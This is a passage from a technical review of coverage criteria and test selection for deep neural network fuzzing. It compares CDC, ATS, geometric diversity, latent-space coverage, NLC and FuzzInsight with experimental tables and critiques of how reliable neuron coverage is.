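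The grid also gives a coverage percentage, which a distance threshold on logits can't. Here the tests cover 3 of 30 cells, or 10%. The maximum is 70%, because the highest of three probabilities is never below one third, so three cells in each row stay empty. Checking a cell takes the same time no matter how many tests the fuzzer has kept, and the model only has to return its top label and that label's probability.

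A drawback of CDC is that it ignores the probabilities of the other classes. Outputs of (0.65, 0.35, 0) and (0.65, 0, 0.35) for classes A, B and C share a cell, although the second most likely class is B in one case and C in the other. Distances between logits would separate them. The cell boundaries are also arbitrary, since 0.699 and 0.701 fall in different cells while 0.601 and 0.699 share one.

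### What CoDoFuzz found

Gupta and colleagues chose this measure after looking at a CIFAR-10 network with 94% accuracy. Most of its correct answers had high probabilities, while the probabilities of its wrong answers varied widely. A fuzzer that has to fill the whole grid therefore collects many inputs that get low-probability answers, and many of those answers will be errors.

They compared CDC with ten other criteria on six networks, using the same mutations and 1,000 seeds each time. Runs stopped after 10,000 iterations or six hours. The table gives the average number of misclassified images kept, followed by the number of distinct errors, meaning different pairs of true and predicted label:

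| Criterion | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 1; 1 | 213; 52 | 62; 28 | 146; 91 | 286; 191 |
| Neuron boundary | 12; 10 | 280; 58 | 313; 57 | 960; 480 | 2,002; 983 |
| k-multisection | 50; 22 | 348; 46 | 886; 66 | 2,035; 643 | 3,024; 1,119 |
| TensorFuzz's distance | 459; 48 | 525; 61 | 1,756; 84 | 2,762; 891 | 3,143; 1,119 |
| CDC | 1,487; 57 | 2,425; 72 | 2,496; 83 | 3,704; 1,059 | 5,206; 1,660 |

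CDC collected the most errors on all six networks, but its lead over TensorFuzz's rule is much smaller when counting distinct kinds of error. On MNIST, it kept more than three times as many errors as TensorFuzz's rule but only 19% more kinds. On CIFAR-10, it found one kind fewer, which contradicts the paper's claim that CDC found the most kinds on every dataset.

Part of CDC's lead in raw errors comes from how many tests each criterion can keep. The MNIST network has 236 neurons, so neuron coverage could add at most 236 mutants, while CDC's grid had room for thousands. The paper doesn't report what share of each test set was wrong, and CDC's design would itself lead to a high share. Even a perfectly calibrated model, whose answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, would be wrong on about 45% of tests if their probabilities were spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.

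The comparison with TensorFuzz also omits the closest alternative to CDC, a distance rule on logits with a threshold tuned to each network. Gupta and colleagues instead measured distances over all layers, which they consider more powerful than using the last layer alone, and set the threshold to 10 for every network. They also did not include a run that chose at random which mutants to keep.

Retraining on the images collected with CDC raised accuracy on randomly altered CIFAR-10 images from 91.7% to 93.7%. Retraining on those collected with TensorFuzz's rule raised it to 93.8%, so CDC's 740 extra errors brought no visible benefit on this measure.

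### ATS: choosing images to label

ATS, from Gao and colleagues' *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (2022), also compares outputs, but instead of generating images, it chooses a small part of a large unlabelled collection for people to label. It converts each image's list of probabilities into a set of intervals, then gives priority to images that cover intervals the chosen images don't, and to images on which the model is uncertain.

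ATS compares each image with everything the chosen set covers, whereas a distance threshold on logits compares it only with its nearest neighbour. ATS also prioritises images with uncertain predictions, which are more likely to be wrong.

Gao and colleagues report that ATS beat selection by neuron coverage on four datasets, both at finding errors and at improving models. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which presents a competing method, gives some independent figures. They appear to be the percentage of chosen images that the network got wrong when each method selected 5% of the collection:

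| Network | Random | k-multisection | ATS | Uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 21.3 | 42.2 | 58.7 | 61.8 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 18.8 | 25.8 | 60.2 | 58.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 53.3 | 57.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 26.3 | 23.7 | 40.3 | 55.0 |

"Uncertainty alone" refers to DeepGini, which scores an image as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. In the three-class example, the seed scores 0.12 and mutant 2 scores 0.45. DeepGini beat ATS on three of the four networks. Choosing tests with diverse outputs may still reveal a wider variety of errors, but these percentages don't measure that variety.

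### Measuring the images themselves

A tester can also score a set of images without running the model under test. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tried three measures of how varied a test set is, and geometric diversity worked best.

To compare images by content, they pass each one through VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and record its activations after the last convolutional layer. They rescale each of these features to run from 0 to 1 and write the features of each image as one row of a matrix $V$. The diversity of the set $S$ is

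$$G(S) = \det(V V^{T})$$

This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images it is the squared area of a parallelogram, which is thin if the images have similar features. Take two pairs of images with two features each:

| Pair | Feature vectors | $VV^T$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) | rows (0.82, 0.74), (0.74, 0.68) | 0.82 × 0.68 − 0.74² = 0.01 |
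| Different | (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) | rows (0.82, 0.26), (0.26, 0.68) | 0.82 × 0.68 − 0.26² = 0.49 |

The vectors have the same lengths in both pairs, so the second score is 49 times as high only because the angle between them differs.

A duplicate image reduces the volume to zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The volume is also zero when a set contains more images than there are features, just as three vectors in a plane enclose no volume, so larger sets need a layer of VGG-16 with more features. The determinant of a large matrix can exceed what a computer can store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm.

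Geometric diversity was tested on sets of 100 images, starting with a single class and adding others one at a time. It rose with every added class. A measure based on standard deviations was less regular. One based on how well the images compress together didn't rise consistently, and took about an hour to compute for a single set.

### Counting faults instead of errors

In preliminary trials, neither diversity nor coverage was significantly correlated with the share of images that a model got wrong. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suspected that repeated errors with the same cause were hiding the relationship, so they estimated the number of causes:

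1. Collect the images that the model gets wrong, from both the training and test data.
2. Describe each image by its VGG-16 features, its true label and the wrong label.
3. Compress these descriptions to fewer dimensions with an algorithm named UMAP.
4. Group images that lie close together with another algorithm, HDBSCAN, and discard isolated ones.
5. Count each group as one fault.

LeNet-5 on MNIST made 9,270 errors, which formed 85 groups. The number of groups for the other networks ranged from 137 to 187.

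To test whether the errors in a group share a cause, they retrained two CIFAR-10 networks with 85% of the images from one group added to the training data. The two networks then classified an average of 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images correctly, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The images in a group clearly have something in common, but training on similar images would help with similar images even if their errors had several causes. They also didn't retrain the networks without the added images, so some of the 28% to 30% may come from retraining alone.

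### Diversity, coverage and faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for six combinations of network and dataset. For each of these 30 settings, they calculated the correlation between a set's score and the number of faults it revealed. According to the 2023 journal version, these are the numbers of settings with a significant positive correlation:

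| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, by likelihood | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, by distance | 0 |

Surprise coverage measures how unusual the activations are compared with those from the training data. The coverage criteria succeeded in a total of 18 of 210 settings, and chance alone would produce about five successes. Diversity and coverage were also mostly unrelated, with a significant positive correlation in only 13 of 175 settings.

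The relationship between diversity and faults is consistent but not strong. For the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks and one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the 20 correlations lie between 0.25 and 0.39, with an average of 0.31. This consistency is surprising because, if the true correlation were 0.31, a trial with 60 test sets would reach significance only about two times in three. The chance that 20 independent trials would all reach significance is roughly 1 in 2,500. The paper doesn't explain why the results vary so little, so a replication would be valuable.

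Another concern is that VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity score and the fault groups, so a set with varied features might reach more fault groups for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked this by grouping the whole test set, including the images the model got right. Sets that covered more of these general groups didn't reveal more faults, which makes the simplest version of the objection less likely. Measuring diversity with a different network's features would be a stronger check.

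All the measures were quick to compute, taking 0.4 to 49 seconds for 400 MNIST images and LeNet-5. Geometric diversity was three to five times faster than surprise coverage, even including the time to run VGG-16, though neuron coverage and top-k coverage were faster still on LeNet-5. On ResNet-20, k-multisection and boundary coverage took about 25 times as long as the other measures. The time to compute geometric diversity doesn't depend on the size of the model under test, but a search that compares thousands of possible test sets has to recalculate the diversity of each one.

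### Coverage over a generative model

Testers can use geometric diversity to compare test sets, but not to find what a set is missing. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl find these gaps with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, its position in a "latent space", and the decoder turns such numbers back into an image. One number might represent the thickness of a handwritten digit, but the training doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the numbers.

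Byun and colleagues divide each of the $d$ latent dimensions into $k$ ranges that hold equal shares of the training images. This gives $k^d$ cells, and the coverage of a test set $A$ is

$$\mu(A) = \frac{|\{\text{cell}(x) : x \in A\}|}{k^d}$$

With two dimensions divided into ten ranges each, 45 MNIST images covered 34 of the 100 cells. The test set contained no 2s or 6s, and some of the empty cells were where those digits would have fallen. The decoder can generate an image from an empty cell, so the tester can see what kind of image to add.

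The number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. The experiments used seven dimensions with five or six ranges each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells, so 10,000 images could cover at most 12.8% or 3.6% of them. *Input Distribution Coverage*, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, also uses a latent space, but measures combinations of features with combinatorial interaction testing. With five ranges per dimension, requiring only every pair of ranges from two different dimensions would reduce the 78,125 cells to 525 combinations. As *TEASMA* (2023) explains, the measure also counts only images that resemble the training distribution, so a fuzzer can't raise it with unrecognisable noise. *CIT4DNN* later used the same kind of combinations to generate test images.

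Byun and colleagues compared their measure with white-box criteria on nine networks, using each criterion to select up to 10,000 images from a larger collection. On MNIST, 7% to 8% of the images selected by latent-space coverage exposed failures, compared with 11% to 12% of randomly selected images. On dashboard images from a different environment than the training data, the finer grid raised the share from 16–17% to 40–65%. Ranking those images by the model's uncertainty raised it further, to 56–78%. However, latent-space coverage produced a more balanced selection, with steering angles that matched the training data more closely than those in a random selection did.

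### What each kind of measure misses

Measures based on inputs give a test set the same score for every model. Byun and colleagues consider this an advantage because developers can reuse the same coverage figures even if they retrain a model hundreds of times. But the score doesn't reflect the weaknesses of a particular model. For example, if adding slight noise to an image makes a 32-bit network and its 16-bit copy disagree, the noisy image will still have almost the same VGG-16 features as the original. Adding it to the test set barely changes the set's diversity, even though it is the only image that exposes the disagreement.

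Output-based measures respond to the model, but they can't distinguish between two causes of the same output. A network might misclassify one ship as a truck because the image is blurred and another because the background contains a road. If both predictions have a probability of 0.69, the images fall in the same CDC cell, and once that cell is full, the fuzzer discards the next such image. ATS and a distance rule on logits would also treat the two images as alike if their full outputs matched.

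*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) combines the two sources of information, using a genetic algorithm to look for sets of images that have high geometric diversity and on which the model is uncertain, as measured by DeepGini's score. The method revealed more faults than nine other selection methods, beating the next best by up to 4 percentage points. The paper counts faults with the same groups of VGG-16 features as before, so this comparison may favour a method that selects for variety in those features.

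## Does coverage find faults? The experiments on neuron coverage

Coverage-guided testing assumes that inputs which raise coverage expose more faults, or make a model more robust when developers retrain it on them. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tested this assumption for neuron coverage and related criteria, and most of their results did not support it.

Coverage can be used to grade a finished test set or to guide a fuzzer, and a criterion can fail at one and still work for the other. If coverage is a good grade, a higher score should mean that the test set reveals more faults. In guided fuzzing, coverage determines which mutants the fuzzer keeps and mutates again. In the earlier three-class example, mutant 2 raises coverage without adding an error, which counts against coverage as a grade, but TensorFuzz needs mutant 2 to reach the misclassified mutant 3.

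### Grading test sets of equal size

Ma and colleagues doubled the size of their test sets when they added adversarial images, which could by itself explain the rise in coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) controlled for test-set size in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. On a CIFAR-10 network, 5,000 test images gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

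They then kept the test set size fixed. For nine pairs of model and dataset, covering images, driving and speech, they drew 500 test sets per attack, each with 1,000 ordinary and adversarial inputs mixed in random proportions. If coverage were a good measure of test quality, sets with more adversarial inputs would have higher coverage. Across 29 combinations of model and attack, the rank correlation for k-multisection coverage exceeded 0.4 only once and was significantly negative 13 times. Strong neuron activation coverage, the share of neurons driven above their training range, did best among the neuron-based criteria, with a correlation above 0.4 in five combinations.

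Surprise coverage based on likelihood did better, with correlations above 0.4 for five of the nine pairs. But it depends on an upper limit meant to exclude irrelevant inputs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation for one attack fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5, and from 0.71 to −0.86 on a CIFAR-10 network.

Adversarial inputs may also be the wrong target for a tester who cares about ordinary mistakes. In test sets without adversarial inputs, no criterion had a correlation above 0.20 with the share of errors. For surprise coverage on LeNet-5, the correlation was only 0.12. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small number of natural errors. This explanation fits LeNet-5, which makes about 13 errors per 1,000 images, but not the two ImageNet models, which misclassify about a third of their images.

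Zenan Li and colleagues had already found no correlation on natural inputs in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner summarise the 2019 paper's argument in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022): the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors. An adversarial image can activate the same neurons as a correctly classified one, so the criterion may count that behaviour as covered before anyone finds the error. Natural errors are rare, so most newly covered behaviour contains none.

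Even when coverage correlates positively with adversarial inputs, the correlation may not reflect errors. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) added adversarial noise to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images but kept only changes that left the network's predictions intact. Noise from Carlini and Wagner's attack raised strong neuron activation coverage on a ResNet-50 by 2.3 percentage points, although the full set of 10,000 unaltered test images had not raised it at all. Since the predictions had not changed, the increase came from the noise rather than from errors. Noise from a second attack left coverage unchanged.

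### Coverage and robust models

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared models instead of test sets. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one separately on adversarial images from three attacks, for a total of 100 models. They ran the standard test images through every model and compared each model's coverage with two estimates of its robustness. One was the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input must change before its label can change. The other was the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

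Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive result was a weak one for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

We can learn little about finding faults from this comparison, because the test images were the same throughout and all the differences in coverage came from the models. The equivalent for ordinary software would be to run one set of inputs through a hundred programs and check whether the programs that executed more of their lines had fewer bugs.

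Dong and colleagues' second analysis is more relevant. They checked whether robustness improved more where the adversarial images had added more coverage, and found no positive correlation for any criterion. They suggest that retraining differs from fixing a bug because it can produce a rather different model. If so, a test may expose a real fault even if retraining on it doesn't make the model more robust.

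### Tests built to raise neuron coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, changed coverage deliberately. They took two gradient-based attacks and added a term that rewards even activation across a layer. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the search then minimises

$$c \cdot L(x+\delta) + \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty + \lambda \sum_l D(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U)$$

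where $\delta$ is the change to the image. The attack loss $L$ falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer, and $c$ sets its weight. $D$ measures how far the activations of layer $l$ are from the uniform distribution $U$, in which all neurons are equally active. A large $\lambda$ pulls every neuron towards the average and so switches on inactive ones.

Harel-Canada and colleagues made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, for eight networks. As $\lambda$ increased, the attacks succeeded less often:

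| $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

This decline doesn't show that coverage itself is harmful, because any second goal can divert the search from changing the label, and the experiment included no test of a goal unrelated to coverage. It is also unclear whether the effect of DeepXplore's coverage term comes from coverage itself.

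Harel-Canada and colleagues also calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of altered images that fooled the network, for 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. The correlation was strongly positive in two and negative in 33. They conclude that raising coverage is likely to harm defect detection, but most of the negative correlations were weak. Only ten were below −0.3, while eight correlations were above 0.3. On one CIFAR-10 network, both attacks gave correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. The results are stronger evidence that neuron coverage is unreliable than that raising it does harm.

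The evidence on image quality is more one-sided. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two automatic scores from research on image generators to measure how natural the images looked. Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 results, and only one result showed a strong relationship in the other direction.

Higher coverage also went with less evenly spread predicted labels in 21 of 64 results, while three strongly supported the opposite. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes predictions towards those classes. A fuzzer that rewards neuron activation could have the same bias.

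Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, though they don't call it useless. Their experiment uses coverage to guide a gradient search, as in DeepXplore. It doesn't test coverage as a rule for deciding which random mutants to keep.

### Retraining on errors that raise coverage

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated a 2020 study by Shenao Yan and colleagues and extended it with a larger network and a set of satellite images. They transformed training images with DeepHunter's mutations and collected the transformed images that the model got wrong. They then retrained some models on the collected images that raised coverage and others on those that didn't.

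The comparison is useful because both groups consist of errors made with the same mutations. The retrained models did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures, which included accuracy under attack and confidence in wrong answers (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). But the paper doesn't give the size of the differences, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

The replication also confirmed that none of the measures improved steadily as the training data gained coverage. Steady improvement is a demanding standard, because randomness in training can interrupt a real upward trend.

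Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran a similar comparison on YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects. They trained it to find people in crowds and counted an altered image as a bug if the detection score fell to 60% of its original value or less, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. For some models, the altered image also had to produce higher coverage than the original. They then retrained the detector on the bugs.

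Retraining with ordinary changes such as dimming and cropping improved the score on adversarial images by an average of 60.3% with the coverage requirement and 63.5% without it. Only two models in this comparison were retrained without the requirement, and their scores improved by 58.3% and 68.6%. The gap between those two is about three times the gap between the averages, so the experiment can't show that coverage makes retraining less effective, and it gives no sign that coverage helps.

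### Different methods, different defects

Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with two gradient-based attacks, which produced significantly higher error rates (p < 0.001). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the attacks use gradients to decide how to change each pixel, while DeepHunter picks its transformations at random.

The retraining results were more favourable to DeepHunter. After adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist gradient-based attacks, the models did worse on DeepHunter's test cases than before (p = 0.024). Training on DeepHunter's cases didn't fix the weaknesses that the attacks had found either. So a tool that finds fewer errors can still be worth running, because it may find defects that the other tool misses.

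Yang and colleagues also tested a version of DeepHunter limited to contrast, brightness, noise and other changes to pixel values. Adversarial training didn't repair the errors from this version either. Rotation and blur, which DeepHunter can apply and the attacks don't, therefore don't fully explain why the training failed.

DeepHunter may have found these defects because of its mutations rather than its coverage criterion. A fuzzer that applied the same random mutations but ignored coverage might find the same defects, and Yang and colleagues didn't run one.

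### NLC: measuring how a layer's outputs vary

Yuan and colleagues offer another reply to the negative results: the criteria were poor, but the idea of coverage may still be sound. Their replacement, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), treats each layer as a unit and measures how its neurons vary together. For neurons $i$ and $j$ with outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$, the covariance over a test set is

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big]$$

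It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. When $i = j$, it is the neuron's variance. NLC adds up the absolute values of all the covariances in a layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons $m_l$, and adds the results for all layers:

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} |\Sigma^l_{ij}|$$

NLC has no threshold to tune. It is also quick to update, because it needs only a running average and covariance for each layer. Processing 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 4.4 seconds, compared with 75.9 seconds for TensorFuzz's distance rule. But covariance grows with the square of the outputs, so a layer with outputs ten times as large has a hundred times the influence.

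NLC also doesn't necessarily reward new combinations. Take the two neurons in the earlier clown example, with outputs of (1, 0) for the nose, (0, 1) for the red car and (1, 1) for the clown:

| Test set | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose and red car | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nose, red car and clown | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0.17 |

Adding the clown lowers NLC, so a fuzzer guided by NLC would discard the picture that TensorFuzz would keep. Real layers have many more neurons, but the example shows that wide variation and new combinations are different.

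As a grade for the diversity of a test set, NLC did well. Yuan and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 test set with noisy copies of just 100 of its images. These are the increases over the training data on a ResNet-50:

| Test set | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | TensorFuzz's rule, threshold 10 | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different images | 2.15 points | 55 vectors | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies | 4.54 points | 60 vectors | 0.47 |
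| 10,000 noisy copies | 2.52 points | 44 vectors | 0.05 |

Neuron coverage scores both sets of copies higher than the real test set. TensorFuzz's rule correctly scores the test set above the set of copies of the same size, but scores the much larger set of copies slightly above the test set. Across three networks, two datasets and three thresholds, TensorFuzz's rule put all three sets in the expected order in only 4 of 18 cases, all 4 on ImageNet. NLC did so for every network.

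### Switching the guidance off

To test whether coverage guidance helps, an experiment has to run the same fuzzer with and without it. In their 2025 survey of 89 papers, Guo and colleagues list only eight that examine how guidance affects input generation, and they conclude that researchers haven't explored this enough.

Yuan and colleagues' fuzzing experiment comes close to such a test, and it includes TensorFuzz's distance rule. They fuzzed two ResNet-50 networks for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours, starting from 1,000 images. In each round, the fuzzer chose a seed and tried up to 50 mutants until one passed a validity check and raised coverage. The random version kept its first mutant every time and skipped both checks. Each cell shows how many of the kept images were errors:

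| Rule for keeping mutants | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| TensorFuzz's distance | 37 of 52 | 7,902 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

On both datasets, the random version and NLC kept the same number of mutants, so changes could accumulate in both corpora at the same rate. NLC's lead is therefore evidence that the choice of mutants matters.

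The random version isn't a perfect control because it skipped the validity check. The ImageNet run guided by top-k patterns is a better one. On that network, all 50,000 noisy copies of a few images had counted as new patterns, so this rule accepts almost any valid mutant. The run found 7,190 errors, while NLC found 39% more and TensorFuzz's rule found 10% more. The number of classes the errors covered varied less, with 711 for top-k patterns, 708 for TensorFuzz's rule and 732 for NLC.

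Runs with the same number of rounds can use different numbers of queries. With a selective rule, the fuzzer may try many mutants before keeping one, while with a permissive rule it usually keeps the first. The paper doesn't report how many mutants each run generated, so NLC and TensorFuzz's rule may have needed far more queries to find their extra errors.

Some of the low scores are also partly due to the settings. With a threshold of 10, TensorFuzz's rule kept only 52 mutants on CIFAR-10, but the entire test set had produced only 55 new vectors at that threshold. The zero scores for k-multisection coverage are harder to explain, because noisy copies of 100 images had raised that coverage by 27 percentage points on the same CIFAR-10 network.

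### How much of this applies to TensorFuzz

Most of the negative evidence concerns criteria that TensorFuzz doesn't use, and Zenan Li's group, Dong, Harel-Canada and Yang did not test its distance rule. Surprise coverage is more similar to that rule because it also compares whole activation vectors, but it measures how far an input lies from the training data, while TensorFuzz measures how far it lies from the inputs already in the corpus. TensorFuzz therefore stops counting an unusual image as new once the corpus contains similar ones, even though the image's surprise score remains high.

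The size of TensorFuzz's corpus measures how widely the fuzzer has explored at a given threshold, but a larger corpus doesn't mean the model has been tested better.

The 10% gain on ImageNet is modest evidence that the distance rule helps guide a search towards wrong labels. DFLARE gives stronger evidence that novelty can help a search, but it combined novelty with a score for how close two models were to disagreeing, and TensorFuzz has no such score. A tester looking for wrong labels can usually supply one, and BET's results suggest that this is the better approach.

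These studies all looked for wrong predictions, so they provide no evidence on whether coverage helps find NaNs. The evidence on NaNs is still TensorFuzz's own comparison with random search.

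## FuzzInsight: what coverage guidance costs in computing time

A coverage-guided fuzzer has to measure the coverage of every mutant, which on a large network can take far longer than running the network. In October 2026, Vekariya and colleagues compared how long different criteria take. They ran FuzzInsight with seven coverage criteria and three rules for choosing seeds, giving each combination 15,000 iterations on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The networks ranged from the small LeNet-5 to VGG-16. The mutations imitate conditions such as fog, rain and motion blur, with no limit on how far a pixel may move.

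Neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and neuron boundary coverage track individual neurons throughout the network. The other four criteria use only the logits and compare a mutant's values with those of the training images.

### Distance from the training data

Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo defined likelihood surprise in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018). It estimates how densely the training vectors fill the space around a new vector. If $a(x)$ is the vector for input $x$ and $T$ is the training set, then

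$$\text{surprise}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i \in T} K\big(a(x) - a(x_i)\big)\right)$$

The function $K$ is bell-shaped and largest when the two vectors are equal. The average is small where training vectors are sparse, so its negative logarithm is large there.

Mahalanobis surprise replaces the individual training vectors with a mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for the predicted class $c$:

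$$\text{surprise}(x) = (a(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (a(x) - \mu_c)$$

It allows for classes that spread more in some directions than in others. Suppose a class has a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, with no covariance. A vector 2 units from the mean scores 1 if it is offset along the first axis and 4 if it is offset along the second. A third version, distance-based surprise, finds the nearest training vector of the predicted class, then divides the distance to it by the distance from that training vector to the nearest one in another class. This version is slower because it searches the training data for every mutant.

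Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, proposed a simpler measure. For each class $i$, they average the training vectors to get a centre $c_i$, then calculate how far the test images $S_i$ of that class lie from it:

$$\mathrm{LSCD}_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{x \in S_i} \lVert a(x) - c_i \rVert$$

The overall score is the average over all classes. Suppose the centre of class A in the earlier three-class example is (5, 0, 0):

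| Input | Logits | Distance from centre | FuzzInsight's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (4, 1, 0) | 1.41 | – |
| Mutant 1 | (3.8, 1.1, 0.1) | 1.63 | keep |
| Mutant 2 | (2.9, 1.9, 0.2) | 2.84 | keep |
| Mutant 3 | (1.9, 2.4, 0.3) | 3.93 | save as an error |
| More confident mutant | (5.1, 0.2, −0.1) | 0.24 | drop |

Mutants 1, 2 and 3 together have a class dispersion of (1.63 + 2.84 + 3.93) / 3 = 2.80.

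FuzzInsight keeps a correctly classified mutant if it lies farther from the centre than its parent does. It doesn't compare the mutant with the rest of the corpus, so it can still add a near-copy of an existing entry. The surprise criteria work the same way but use surprise instead of distance. All four therefore push the search away from the training data and don't record which behaviour the tests have already exercised. In this example, class dispersion leads to the same choices as a search for a smaller gap between the top two logits.

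The 2025 paper used class dispersion to grade test sets, as a substitute for mutation testing that needs less computation. In mutation testing, the tester trains deliberately faulty copies of a network and measures how well the test set exposes them. Across 129 faulty copies of three classifiers, class dispersion correlated at 0.87 with this measure, compared with 0.25 for distance-based surprise. Part of the correlation may come from comparing ordinary images with fuzzed ones that the network got wrong. Class dispersion also doesn't measure variety, since a hundred copies of one image score the same as the image alone.

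### Two hours or two days

Vekariya and colleagues' runs took an average of 128 minutes across the four datasets with class dispersion, 148 with likelihood surprise and 152 with Mahalanobis surprise. Runs with neuron coverage took about 18.6 hours, 8.7 times as long as with class dispersion, and runs with k-multisection coverage took more than 52 hours.

The gap in computing time between criteria depends heavily on the network. On LeNet-5, neuron coverage took 184 minutes and class dispersion took 112. On VGG-16, class dispersion took 126 minutes, but neuron coverage took 40 hours and k-multisection coverage took six and a half days. Switching from neuron coverage to a late-layer criterion therefore saves little time on small networks.

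Some of the extra time probably comes from the software rather than the criteria. For k-multisection coverage, a program can find the right section in one step, by dividing the distance of a neuron's output above its training minimum by the width of a section. Vekariya and colleagues attribute the criterion's slowness to the need to check 1,500 sections for every neuron, which this calculation avoids. Faster hardware may speed up all the criteria in proportion, as they expect, but better code could help some much more than others.

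### Fuzzing a whole batch at once

*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, by Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui, shows how much the code can matter. TensorFuzz runs its mutants through the network in batches, but it adds noise outside the graphics processor and checks coverage one mutant at a time. In their June 2026 paper, Zhang and Sui write every step as an operation on whole arrays. With one row per image, the central part looks roughly like this:

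```
X_new = clip(X + step * direction, low, high)
labels, acts = network(X_new)
fired = abs(acts) > 0.1
new = fired.any(axis=0) & ~covered
keep = (fired & new).any(axis=1) | (labels != correct)
covered = covered | new
```

The arrays `low` and `high` hold the permitted range for every pixel of every image, so one `clip` call enforces all the limits. The array `fired` has a row for each mutant and a column for each neuron. A neuron counts as new if at least one mutant in the batch activates it and no mutant in an earlier batch did. If ten mutants in a batch activate the same new neuron, the fuzzer keeps all ten, while a fuzzer that worked through them in order would keep only the first.

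The direction of the change comes from a gradient half the time and is random otherwise. Each seed's chance of selection depends on its score, with 100 points for causing an error and 10 for new coverage.

Zhang and Sui compared this with their own version that handles one input at a time:

| Benchmark | Images per batch | Mutants per second, single → batch | Errors found, single → batch |
|---|---|---|---|
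| Traffic signs | 14–15 | 80 → 418 | 19,229 → 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99–100 | 15 → 524 | 14,562 → 61,527 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 199 | 11 → 431 | 16,890 → 25,274 |

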